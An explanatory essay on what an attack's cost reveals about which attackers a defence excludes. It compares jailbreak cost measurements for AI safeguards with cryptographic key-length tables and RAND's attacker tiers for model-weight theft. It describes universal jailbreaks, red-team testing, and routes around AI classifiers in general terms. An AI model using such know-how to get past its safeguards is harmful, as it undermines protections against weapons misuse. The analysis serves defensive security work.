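# Translating the cost of an attack into the attackers it excludes

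## What does "too expensive for this attacker" claim?

Engineers often describe a defence by what it takes to defeat it. Safe makers rate safes by the time and tools a burglar would need, cryptographers rate keys by the computing power needed to break them, and AI companies have begun to rate the protections on their models by the hours or dollars an attacker must spend to get past them. The attack cost is the money, time, skill and equipment needed to carry out an attack once, under stated conditions. Defenders usually go on to name a class of attacker, such as bored students or criminal gangs, and argue that the cost keeps that class out. They are then using the attack cost as a cost threshold, above which they count those attackers as excluded.

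The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how an expert needed more than seven hours to defeat the protections on one leading model, compared with ten minutes on a model released six months earlier. The institute's testers expected a novice to need far longer. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the same change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

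A reader could easily conclude from this that "these protections stop amateurs", a sentence the Institute did not write. That sentence contains three claims: the attack costs a certain amount, amateurs cannot or will not spend that much, and the risk of harm therefore falls by some amount. Each claim can be true while the next is false, and each needs different evidence. Measuring the cost requires tests of the system, showing that amateurs are excluded requires knowledge of real people and groups, and estimating the fall in risk requires some idea of the harm the excluded people would otherwise have done.

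### Attackers, testers and safeguards

Security specialists sort threat actors, the people, groups or states that might carry out an attack, into tiers by resources and skill, such as amateurs, criminal groups and states. A cost threshold needs a more precise term than "amateur". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches the whole argument an AI developer might use to show that its product is safe enough to release. It defines a novice as an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 available.

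The novice has to defeat the safeguards, the measures that stop an AI system from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers) and ban the accounts of users who keep asking. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these measures. Many jailbreaks unlock only one kind of answer, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests at the Institute, Xander Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a user can follow repeatedly to get harmful, accurate information.

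Red teams look for such recipes on the defender's behalf. They are testers who are paid or invited to attack a system. Because they stand in for the threat actor, any attack cost they measure is, strictly, their own cost.

All of this assumes that the developer hosts the model and can monitor its use. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, users can disable its monitors, and the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts. A cost threshold for an open-weight model is therefore much harder to justify.

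### What a measured cost covers

The components of an attack's cost do not convert freely into one another. An hour of a novice's time is worth less than an hour of an expert's, because the novice may lack ideas that the expert would try early on, and no number of extra hours is certain to make up for them. Money can sometimes replace skill if the attacker hires an expert, but that person also becomes a witness. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a book chapter on estimating what attacks cost, counts burglary as expensive because the burglar risks jail and will demand a significant sum to take that risk. Bribery also counts as expensive, because the employee who takes the money may lose a job and gain a criminal record. Hacking through a firewall, by contrast, mostly takes skill.

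The risk of arrest thus belongs in the attack cost even when no money changes hands. AI developers can impose a version of this risk by banning accounts and reporting users to the authorities. An ordinary red-team exercise may miss it entirely because testers don't face arrest. Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers continue after conduct that would have gotten a real user banned, and adding the hours that user would have lost to the testers' recorded time.

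A dollar figure needs the same care. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, launched its public ranking of AI models in July 2026 with the statement that "Every frontier AI model has a price to break". Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), defines that price as what an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak, and warns that it is not a market price. Where the testers found no jailbreak, they reported a lower limit, which holds only for their search method. The results also depended a good deal on skill. In the technical report behind the ranking, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found several times as many universal jailbreaks in the two weaker models when experts put the attacks together as when a program combined the same elements at random.

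The conditions of a test also fix the route that the attacker takes. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) draws the ways of reaching a goal as branches of a tree and gives the goal the cost of its cheapest branch. In its example, the cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay and the bribe rises to $80,000, opening the safe costs only $60,000, presumably because the attacker can hire thugs to make threats instead.

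Attackers may be able to reach an AI model by routes other than its public service. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an admission by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had that access. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic said many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less skilled weapon-makers it worries about. A red team could have tested the public service for that whole year without measuring the cost of becoming a contractor.

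The cost of an attack also depends on whether the attacker has to discover the method. The seven hours in the Institute's test were the cost of discovering a jailbreak. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum faces only the marginal cost, the extra cost of one more attack for an actor who already has the tools. Clymer and colleagues point out that people who intend no harm may find and share jailbreaks, which novices can then use. In a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic accordingly scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from the effort of turning it into a working attack. A universal jailbreak that took months of specialist work and then leaked would have a high discovery cost but a marginal cost near zero.

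Before a defender applies a red team's result to novices, Clymer and colleagues ask for evidence that the testers are more competent on average than those novices, have comparable or better resources, and earn large sums for succeeding. The test requests must resemble what a real attacker would ask, and the safeguards tested must be no stronger than those users will meet. A defender can gather most of this evidence without knowing who the attackers are, which is partly why cost figures are much easier to get than claims about which attackers are excluded.

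### Cannot pay and will not pay

Schneier argued that "security" has no meaning until someone answers "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" Developers do not always answer these questions. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about returning a model to the market, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", but did not say how costly or for whom. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent, and adds that it is valuable to name the threat actors and any assumptions.

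An actor may not attack because it lacks the means, or because it has the means but chooses not to use them. Willingness to pay is how much time or money an actor would spend on an attempt, which often differs from how much it could spend. Schneier's bored graduate students, who study a system's security for its own sake, could perhaps raise the money for a small bribe, but a defender usually need not worry that they will offer one. Organised criminals will risk prison, and some terrorists will die for their goal, so a defence that relies on the fear of arrest has less effect on the criminals and almost none on those terrorists. A fanatic, by contrast, may be willing to spend anything but have no money, laboratory or training.

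Nearly everyone can find seven hours, so an attack that takes an expert seven hours excludes a novice only if the novice lacks the skill to use the time well or does not care enough to try. The defender should know which reason applies. Clymer and colleagues count a case as a misuse attempt only when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The hours alone should deter few people that committed, so the defence against them has to come from the difficulty of the work. Someone with only an idle question, however, may give up at the first refusal.

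Willingness also depends on what the attack is worth to the attacker. An AI system helps with a harmful project partly by saving time. In easy cases, as Clymer and colleagues observe, experts can simply judge whether breaking the safeguards would take longer than the help would save. If it would, a sensible attacker abandons the AI system, but not necessarily the attack. Offenders may move to another target, method or tool when one becomes harder, which criminologists call displacement. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says plainly that someone refused by one model will probably try several others.

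Further testing of the model cannot settle these questions. In draft guidance on misuse, NIST, the US standards agency, attributes the risk in part to malicious actors' motivations, resources and constraints. To show that a tier of attackers cannot carry out the attack, a defender needs facts about their budgets, training and access to equipment. To show that they will not, the defender needs some record of what such people have spent, what they tried and where they gave up. That record is hard to assemble for rare crimes. Clymer and colleagues use the judgement of experts on the threat instead, and they describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

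The two kinds of exclusion can also end for different reasons. An actor who could not mount an attack may become able to when prices fall or a technique leaks, and a defender can watch for both. A change of motive, caused for example by a war or a personal grievance, may give no outward sign.

### Fewer attackers and less risk

A defence can exclude most threat actors without removing most of the risk. Suppose a hundred people would each attempt an attack. Ninety-five are amateurs with a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, and five are trained people with a one in ten chance. A defence that stops every amateur and no one else excludes 95% of the actors but removes only about a sixth of the expected successes.

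Such a defence may still be worth having. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight AI release, covers safeguards that sophisticated users can remove but that can still deter opportunistic ones. Releasing an AI model with these safeguards can be better than releasing it without them, provided that the misuse they prevent outweighs the friction they cause for people doing defensive work. That depends on how much harm the opportunistic users would have done, which can't be determined from the number of people deterred.

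With AI safeguards, excluding amateurs can instead remove most of the danger, because AI may give them the most uplift. Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of causing harm, or in the harm caused, that a tool provides over what was already available. Suppose an AI system raised each amateur's chance in the example to one in fifty and did nothing for the trained five. Keeping the amateurs away from the system would then remove about three quarters of the danger. Anthropic made a similar judgment about its own models in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but did not replace the rare expert talent needed for a novel one. If that is right, much of the added risk comes from people whom a cost threshold might stop.

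The argument then depends on the judgement that experts gain little from the AI system. Clymer and colleagues make this judgement explicit in their sample argument, which claims that the system poses no risk above the chosen level except by helping novices along one particular path to harm. The support they list is expert assessment of tests of the model's capabilities. If that assessment is wrong, a red-team result that is correct for novices would still leave most of the risk in place, and the result would not reveal the error.

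An attacker who gets an answer out of a model may still be unable to do harm with it. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its measure of success, the model's compliance with forbidden requests, may not indicate risk, since it does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. An attack with a low cost may therefore pose little risk. An attack with a high cost may also pose little risk, if the attacker could have got the same information elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. On its draft scale, a jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would rate as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

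To estimate the fall in risk, a defender therefore needs to know how many attempts there would be, how likely each would be to succeed with and without the tool, and how much harm a successful attempt would do. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in a formal risk model. The estimate also needs a date. The Institute expects the cost of building an AI system with any given capability to keep falling, making it steadily harder to ensure that every system with that capability has good safeguards. It thinks strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point at which dangerous uses become cheap and widely available, giving governments and defenders an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare.

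## How did cryptographers match key lengths to budgets?

Cryptographers can often calculate the cost of an attack without carrying it out. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of bits (ones and zeros). In a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver hold the same key. Someone who intercepts the message can try one key after another until the text becomes readable. This is called a brute-force search. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, compared it to opening a safe by dialling every combination in turn.

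A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the search and ten added bits multiply it by 1,024. On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through the search. A 40-bit key takes about 2³⁹ trials, or 550 billion, and a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as many. A system's work factor is the minimum effort needed to break it. If no attack on a cipher is faster than trying every key, the key length determines the work factor.

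Blaze and colleagues, a group of seven cryptographers and computer scientists, priced three kinds of equipment to work out what it would cost to try a given number of keys. Ordinary computers were free to people who already had access to them but tested keys slowly. A $200 programmable chip tested 30 million keys a second, about a thousand times as many as a PC. A custom chip designed for one cipher cost $10 and tested 200 million keys a second, but it required so much engineering and such large orders that only well-funded organisations could obtain it.

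The search can also be split among machines. Twice as many chips find the key in half the time, and the cost per key stays the same as long as the chips are kept in use. The group could therefore calculate from an attacker's budget how long the attacker would need to find a key.

### The 1996 table

The table below gives the group's estimates for late 1995. The 40-bit column mattered because US export rules generally limited mass-market software to keys of that length. The 56-bit column covers the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in the 1970s. The dollar figures in brackets are average hardware costs per key.

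| Attacker | Budget | Equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Bits needed for protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Tiny | Scavenged computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Hacker | $400 | Programmable chip | 5 hours ($0.08) | 38 years ($5,000) | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes ($0.08) | 556 days ($5,000) | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Programmable chips | 24 seconds ($0.08) | 19 days ($5,000) | 60 |
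| | | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds ($0.001) | 3 hours ($38) | |
| Big company | $10 million | Programmable chips | 0.7 seconds ($0.08) | 13 hours ($5,000) | 70 |
| | | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds ($0.001) | 6 minutes ($38) | |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds ($0.001) | 12 seconds ($38) | 75 |

A 40-bit key excluded almost no attackers. Two French graduate students had recently recovered one in a few days using idle time on their school's computers, at no cost to themselves or the school.

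For DES the group did set a cost threshold, judging that a 56-bit key gave substantial security against casual intruders who scavenge computer time or spend a few hundred dollars. Against an opponent with $10,000, it gave about 18 months of protection, which they thought adequate for many commercial purposes. An opponent with $300,000 could cut that to 19 days with off-the-shelf chips or three hours with custom ones. They considered even the $300 million machine plausible, since it would cost less than the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to salvage a single Russian submarine.

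In the table, an agency with $300 million searches about a thousand times faster than a department with $300,000, and ten more key bits cancel that advantage. A slightly longer key can therefore protect a defender who has badly underestimated an attacker's budget.

### What the $38 assumes

The cost of $38 per key applies only to an attacker who wants thousands of keys, because Blaze and colleagues spread the price of the machine over three years of continuous searching. The table's "3 hours" per key for a $300,000 machine is rounded, and the 40-bit figures imply a little over three and a quarter hours. At that pace the machine finds about 8,000 keys in three years, or roughly $38 each. A $10 million machine costs 33 times as much and finds 33 times as many keys, so the cost per key is the same. The calculation covers only hardware, not electricity or staff.

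An attacker who wants a single key has to buy the whole machine, so that key costs $300,000 minus the machine's resale value. An attacker with one worthwhile target a day pays about $270 per key. The estimate of $5,000 per DES key for the hacker's $400 programmable chip, at the bottom of the table, has the same weakness. The chip would need 38 years to find one key, and the group assumed that chips last three years.

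The group wrote that the largest budget, $300 million for a machine, might be hard to justify against one target but made sense against a cipher used around the world. The popularity of DES thus lowered the cost of attacking any one of its users.

### From 75 bits to 90

To protect data in 1995 against a big company or an intelligence agency, Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits. That is 19 bits more than DES, which multiplies the search time by 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. The time to recover a key rises from 12 seconds to about 70 days for the agency, and from six minutes to six years for the company with $10 million to spend. The agency could recover only five keys a year, at about $19 million each, and the group remarked that the agency's victims would have to be "fat targets indeed".

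Equipment and secrets both last a long time, so the group wanted encrypted data to remain safe for 20 years. They relied on Moore's law, the observation that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. Each doubling therefore requires one more bit of key length. Computing power would double a little over 13 times in 20 years, which the group rounded up to 14. Adding 14 bits to 75 gives 89, and they recommended 90.

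They also ran the rule backwards to check DES. Seventy-five bits in 1995 corresponded to 61 bits in 1975, when the designers of DES proposed 56. Critics at the time estimated that a machine costing about $20 million could find a DES key every day. The group thought five more bits would have made key recovery barely infeasible.

### How the forecast fared

Blaze and colleagues forecast that in ten years an attacker with $10,000 would be able to find a DES key in less than a week. The rule that computing power doubles every 18 months implies a hundredfold gain over ten years, which cuts the search from 556 days to about five and a half.

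The first public test came two and a half years later, in July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, announced that it had built a DES-breaking machine for less than $250,000. The project's page, *DES Key Search Project*, reports that the machine tested more than 92 billion keys a second and won a public code-breaking contest after 56 hours. The run was lucky, because at that speed the machine could test only about a quarter of the keys in 56 hours. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) gave the average search time as 4.5 days and the machine's price as $220,000.

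*Key Lengths*, a later handbook chapter by the cryptographer Arjen Lenstra, multiplies the price of the equipment by the days it needs and calls the result "dollardays". EFF's machine comes to about a million dollardays, while the 1996 table implies about 40,000 for custom chips and nearly six million for programmable ones. The real machine thus took around 25 times as many dollardays as the custom-chip estimate, even though chips had become cheaper in the meantime. One-time research and design took most of the project's budget, so a second copy would have cost much less, but the machine was also much slower than the table assumed. Dr. Dobb's Journal called earlier predictions of the falling cost "dead-on", which is generous on price. The error did not harm defenders, because it made the attacker look stronger than it was.

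The table was less useful for predicting who would attack. Its rows list hackers, businesses and spies, but EFF was a campaign group that wanted to prove to the US government that DES was insecure. It spent a corporate department's budget to find one key and win a $10,000 prize, which no estimate of the profit from breaking codes would have predicted. The table also rated DES infeasible for a hacker with scavenged computer time, but according to EFF's *Cracking DES*, volunteers had already set the previous contest record of 39 days with a network of tens of thousands of computers.

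WordDisk's *Deep Crack* describes a later machine, COPACOBANA, that broke DES at considerably lower cost, mainly because chips had improved. In July 2012 two security researchers released a cloud service that let members of the public recover a DES key in about 24 hours without building or owning a cracking machine.

Later key-length tables kept the 18-month rule but assumed a different attacker. Lenstra based his standard on the protection DES gave in 1982, when businesses had widely accepted it, and estimated that breaking it then would have cost 40 million dollardays. A key of λ bits offers adequate protection until the year 1982 + 1.5 × (λ − 56). By this formula, 66 bits were adequate until 1997 and 80 bits until 2018, and 86 bits will be adequate until 2027.

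That is about ten bits less than the 1996 group wanted for the same date. Breaking their 75-bit key would have cost an agency $300 million for 70 days, or 21 billion dollardays, about 500 times Lenstra's standard. The two recommendations differ mainly in how strong an attacker they are meant to stop, and measuring chips cannot settle that choice. Lenstra acknowledges this and tells readers who find his standard too strict or too lax to substitute their own year or cost. Giry and Bulens (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, put his formulas on a website alongside recommendations from bodies such as NIST and its German counterpart, the BSI, and call choosing among them "a headache".

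### RSA and the records of 2026

The calculations above apply to ciphers that an attacker can break only by trying keys. RSA, a public-key system, has a known shortcut. Its public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read the messages and forge signatures. Attackers try to recover them with the number field sieve, which is far faster than trying primes one by one.

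An extra bit therefore adds much less security to an RSA key than to a symmetric one. Emmanuel Thomé, a researcher who helped factor the 250-digit number RSA-250 in 2020, told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that the 260-digit RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation. The ten extra digits are about 33 bits, and adding 33 bits to a symmetric key would multiply the work of a brute-force search more than eight billion times. The security of an RSA key is also harder to estimate. In *Large-scale computations for PKC*, Thomé (2024) asks how anyone can convincingly assess the difficulty of attacking key sizes that are out of reach. Public factoring records provide some evidence.

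*RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that the 2020 record took about 2,700 core-years (one core-year is one processor core working for a year) on tens of thousands of machines. In September 2026 two people broke the record within 16 days of each other, both using AI agents that write and run code. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. A Slovak news item, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo), summarises his technical account. Lu used the same algorithm and open-source software as the 2020 team, and Cognition's Devin agents helped him move the heavy computation onto graphics processors (GPUs), tune the settings and organise the runs. The job took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, which he valued at about $414,000. He estimated that sieving, the longest stage, cost about a tenth as much as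 in the best publicly known work. Under the 18-month rule, a tenfold fall in cost would take five years.

Stephen Weis of Anthropic then used Claude to factor an 896-bit number and published the factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). At Lu's price per GPU-day, that would cost roughly $900,000 if the processors were comparable. But Weis used idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Like the French students in 1995, an insider with access to idle machines can pay far less than an outsider who has to rent them.

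In *New RSA number factored*, Cook equates the strength of an 862-bit RSA key with that of a 74-bit symmetric key. That is one bit short of the length the 1996 group wanted against an intelligence agency with $300 million. Lenstra warns that RSA conversions like this can be done in many ways, so the match is only approximate.

Neither record reached 1024 bits, a length that some older systems still use. Ivezic reports Weis as saying that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of data-centre GPUs, and a rough calculation supports this. Thomé's estimate and the two records suggest that each further 33 bits multiplies the work by two or three. At that rate, a 1024-bit key would take 15 to 70 times the work of RSA-896, or about $14 million to $65 million at Lu's prices for someone who rents the processors. It would cost much less for an organisation whose own processors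 would otherwise stand idle. Both Ivezic and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, consider 2048-bit keys still safe from such attacks.

Kovacs reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. A forger does not always need to factor the key. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, describes an attack that forged 1024-bit signatures in 1,380 core-years, about half of what it took to factor RSA-250, a much shorter key. The attack works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that systems normally add, so it threatens few real users.

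Lu's record and the forgery attack lowered costs in different ways, and a forecast can anticipate only one of them. Lenstra distinguishes cheaper computing, which weakens every cipher at a fairly steady rate, from new methods of attack, which usually weaken one type of system and appear irregularly. He could only assume that new methods would keep appearing at their past rate.

### Why budgets were a good guide

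Defenders can estimate how long a brute-force search will take because they know how many keys exist and can time how fast a chip tests them. Once the machine is running, an expert and a novice with identical equipment find the key equally fast on average. People testing an AI model's safeguards don't know how many attempts remain to be tried, and their results vary with their skill.

Matching key lengths to budgets also worked because nobody had found a practical way to break the ciphers faster than trying every key. Blaze and colleagues acknowledged that cryptographers consider it a "rash assumption" that no such method exists, and that many would recommend keys at least twice as long as needed to resist brute force alone. DES earned some trust through decades of public study. Newer schemes have had less scrutiny, and in July 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had helped find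 a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme.

Even a sound cipher blocks only one route of attack. Lenstra notes that attackers usually do better by exploiting faults in the surrounding software or the mistakes of its users. The keys themselves can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) reports RSA keys in real use that contained regular blocks of zeros, including some in certificates issued to large organisations such as Yahoo. Such keys are weak whatever their nominal length. Burglars and fraudsters nearly always have several routes to choose from too, as in Schneier's example of the safe.

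The most important factor was that a large safety margin required little extra computing. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, but at 1995 speeds the agency's $300 million machine would need more than a quadrillion years to find a 128-bit key. Cryptographers who choose such a length don't need to know who wants the data or what they would pay, because no budget comes close to being enough. RSA users have less room to add a margin, since longer keys slow their systems down. AI developers mostly can't add a large one, because stricter safeguards also obstruct legitimate users. They have to set their thresholds much closer to what real attackers can spend, so a mistake about an attacker's budget or motives can decide whether the safeguard holds.

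## How are attackers sorted into tiers?

The 1996 key-length table could sort attackers by budget because trying keys takes little besides hardware. Stealing a file from a company also takes skill, patience and some way into its network or offices, so a scale for that kind of attack has to describe the attackers' abilities and access as well as their budgets. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, offers such a scale. RAND wanted to give AI companies and governments a common way to discuss how well a company protects its models' weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without safeguards or monitoring.

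RAND's scale has five levels of "operational capacity". Each level describes an operation by the people, time and money behind it, and by what the attackers already have when they start.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
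| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
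| 5. Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The budgets count only what attackers spend on the operation itself. The level-four budget of $10 million, shared among 100 people for a year, comes to $100,000 each, which would cover little more than their pay. Their tools come from earlier spending, so a state's marginal cost can be far below what an outsider would pay for the same attack.

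The levels classify operations, so one group can appear at several levels. RAND puts capable hacker groups at level two when their attacks are untargeted or low-priority, and it includes experienced hackers at level one when they send the same attack to everybody. A group's level therefore depends partly on how much effort it is willing to make. A company that can withstand level-two operations knows how much effort its defences can resist, but not which groups will make a greater effort.

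### How 32 experts scored 38 kinds of attack

RAND's researchers interviewed six government information security specialists, six prominent security industry experts, 14 senior staff of leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider threat specialists. With their help, the researchers listed 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights, from tricking employees to seizing the building. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

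The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each level. The researchers showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought wrong. A score that nobody objected to may therefore rest on few opinions. Some experts answered in words or ranges, so each published score is what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. The researchers also discarded any opinion that documented attacks contradicted.

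Each score stands for the chance that one operation succeeds with the method against one target, an average technology company with basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. Success means a real step towards the weights, which need not be the theft itself. These are some of the scores:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
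|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known flaw that the target has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND concludes that eight methods are likely infeasible for levels one to three but feasible for level four or five. They are armed break-ins, planted employees, back doors in security products, reconstructing the model from its answers, side-channel attacks (which read secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions), evading physical access controls, penetrating protected hardware, and using leverage over the whole organisation. Military takeover is a ninth by the same test, since its score in the table rises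 above 1 only at level five.

"Infeasible" here means a chance of success of up to one in five. For five of the eight methods, the level-four score is only 2, so an infeasible attack could have a 19% chance of success and a feasible one 21%. RAND also warns that the scores describe a single operation. If ten gangs each had a 10% chance of success and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%.

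Six of the eight methods belong to categories on which the experts' answers varied widely, such as physical intrusion and human intelligence. The experts agreed much more about purely digital attacks. They also agreed more about levels one to three than about levels four and five, so the claim that criminals would probably fail at the eight methods is better supported than the claim that states would succeed. RAND thinks its assessments may well underestimate the threat, because many national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

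RAND's feasibility scores combine ability with willingness, since they take into account whether the attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks. Level three includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, some of which could surely assemble armed men, yet armed break-ins score 1 at that level. The experts may have thought that such groups would not try, or that gunmen would not know how to exploit a server. These reasons call for different defences, but the score does not distinguish between them.

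RAND uses the 20% line to build five matching security levels. A system at security level three, for example, should be likely to stop operations at capacity level three. RAND generally places a protective measure in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 for the method that measure blocks. By this rule, special defences against planted employees become necessary at security level four. RAND then adjusted the lists of measures after further consultation with experts.

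### The same attackers and a different target

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five capacity levels, with RAND's definitions kept word for word, to the theft of techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are much harder to contain than a leading model's weights, which fill terabytes of storage, because a valuable idea may fit into a few sentences that a stranger overhears at a party.

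The team gathered 20 experts, half of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and listed 44 methods of attack. The experts considered several feasible even for level one, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software. These methods succeed mainly because of human and procedural failures by the defender. The experts also rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level, whereas in 2024 bribery scored 1 for the two lowest levels.

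An amateur with $1,000 and a few days is thus a weak threat to one asset and a serious threat to another in the same building. Part of the difference may come from the method. The 2026 experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score therefore reflects agreement that an attack is feasible, not necessarily a high chance of success.

### Tiers by skill and points for attacks

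The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, sorted attackers by what they can do with software flaws rather than by their resources. Its *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) describes six tiers. Attackers in the lowest two exploit known flaws, those in the middle two can discover new ones, and those in the top two, which consist of states, can create flaws in products that their targets will later use. In the highest tier, a state combines hacking with its other military and intelligence powers.

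RAND's scores for 2024 mostly follow the same order. Amateurs have an even chance of succeeding with a known flaw, while finding a new one becomes likely only at level three. But RAND's experts also gave level-three groups a 60–80% chance of getting in through outside software that the target builds into its own. The Board had treated much of this kind of tampering as something only states could do. Software companies now depend so heavily on open-source components that planting a flaw can be cheap, and a tier that the Board defined by a rare skill can grow as the skill spreads. States may also pass their capabilities to lower tiers. *Consider this Defense Science Board warning in light of the OPM hack*, a summary of the Board's report on the technology blog CTOvision, mentions the danger that well-resourced adversaries could do this.

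Evaluators using Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, score attacks first and then draw conclusions about attackers. Under the scheme's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), they estimate an attack's "attack potential" by adding points for five factors: time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, difficulty of getting access to the product, and equipment. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, lists ranges of up to 19 points for time, 11 for inside knowledge, 10 for access and 8 for expertise.

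Suppose that someone buys an electronic door lock, finds published instructions for defeating it, and spends three days following them on an ordinary laptop. The calculation is short:

- Time: under a week, 1 point.
- Expertise: a layman can do it, 0 points.
- Knowledge of the product: public, 0 points.
- Access: unlimited, since the attacker owns a copy of the lock, 0 points.
- Equipment: standard, 0 points.

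The total is 1. Totals up to 9 count as basic attack potential, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, 20 to 24 as high, and 25 or more as beyond high. An attacker with basic potential can therefore defeat the lock. If the maker fixes the flaw and the easiest remaining attack takes experts from several fields more than six months, that attack scores 19 for time and 8 for expertise, a total of 27. This is beyond high, so the evaluator can certify the lock against attackers with high potential.

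Adding the factors makes them interchangeable, which can mislead because the total measures how hard an attack is overall, not who can carry it out. An attack that needs several experts for less than a week scores 9 and counts as basic. An attack that a layman can carry out alone in seven months scores 19 and counts as moderate. A defender worried about patient amateurs should fear the second attack more, because an amateur can't supply the experts needed for the first.

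The version for smart cards deals with another weakness by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its use. According to GlobalPlatform, more than four months of work scores 6 points if it is needed to find the method and 10 if it is needed to exploit it. Inside knowledge scores up to 9 points for discovery and up to 5 for use. As with a leaked jailbreak, the distinction matters because people who didn't discover an attack can still use it.

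### The actors in Anthropic's safety policy

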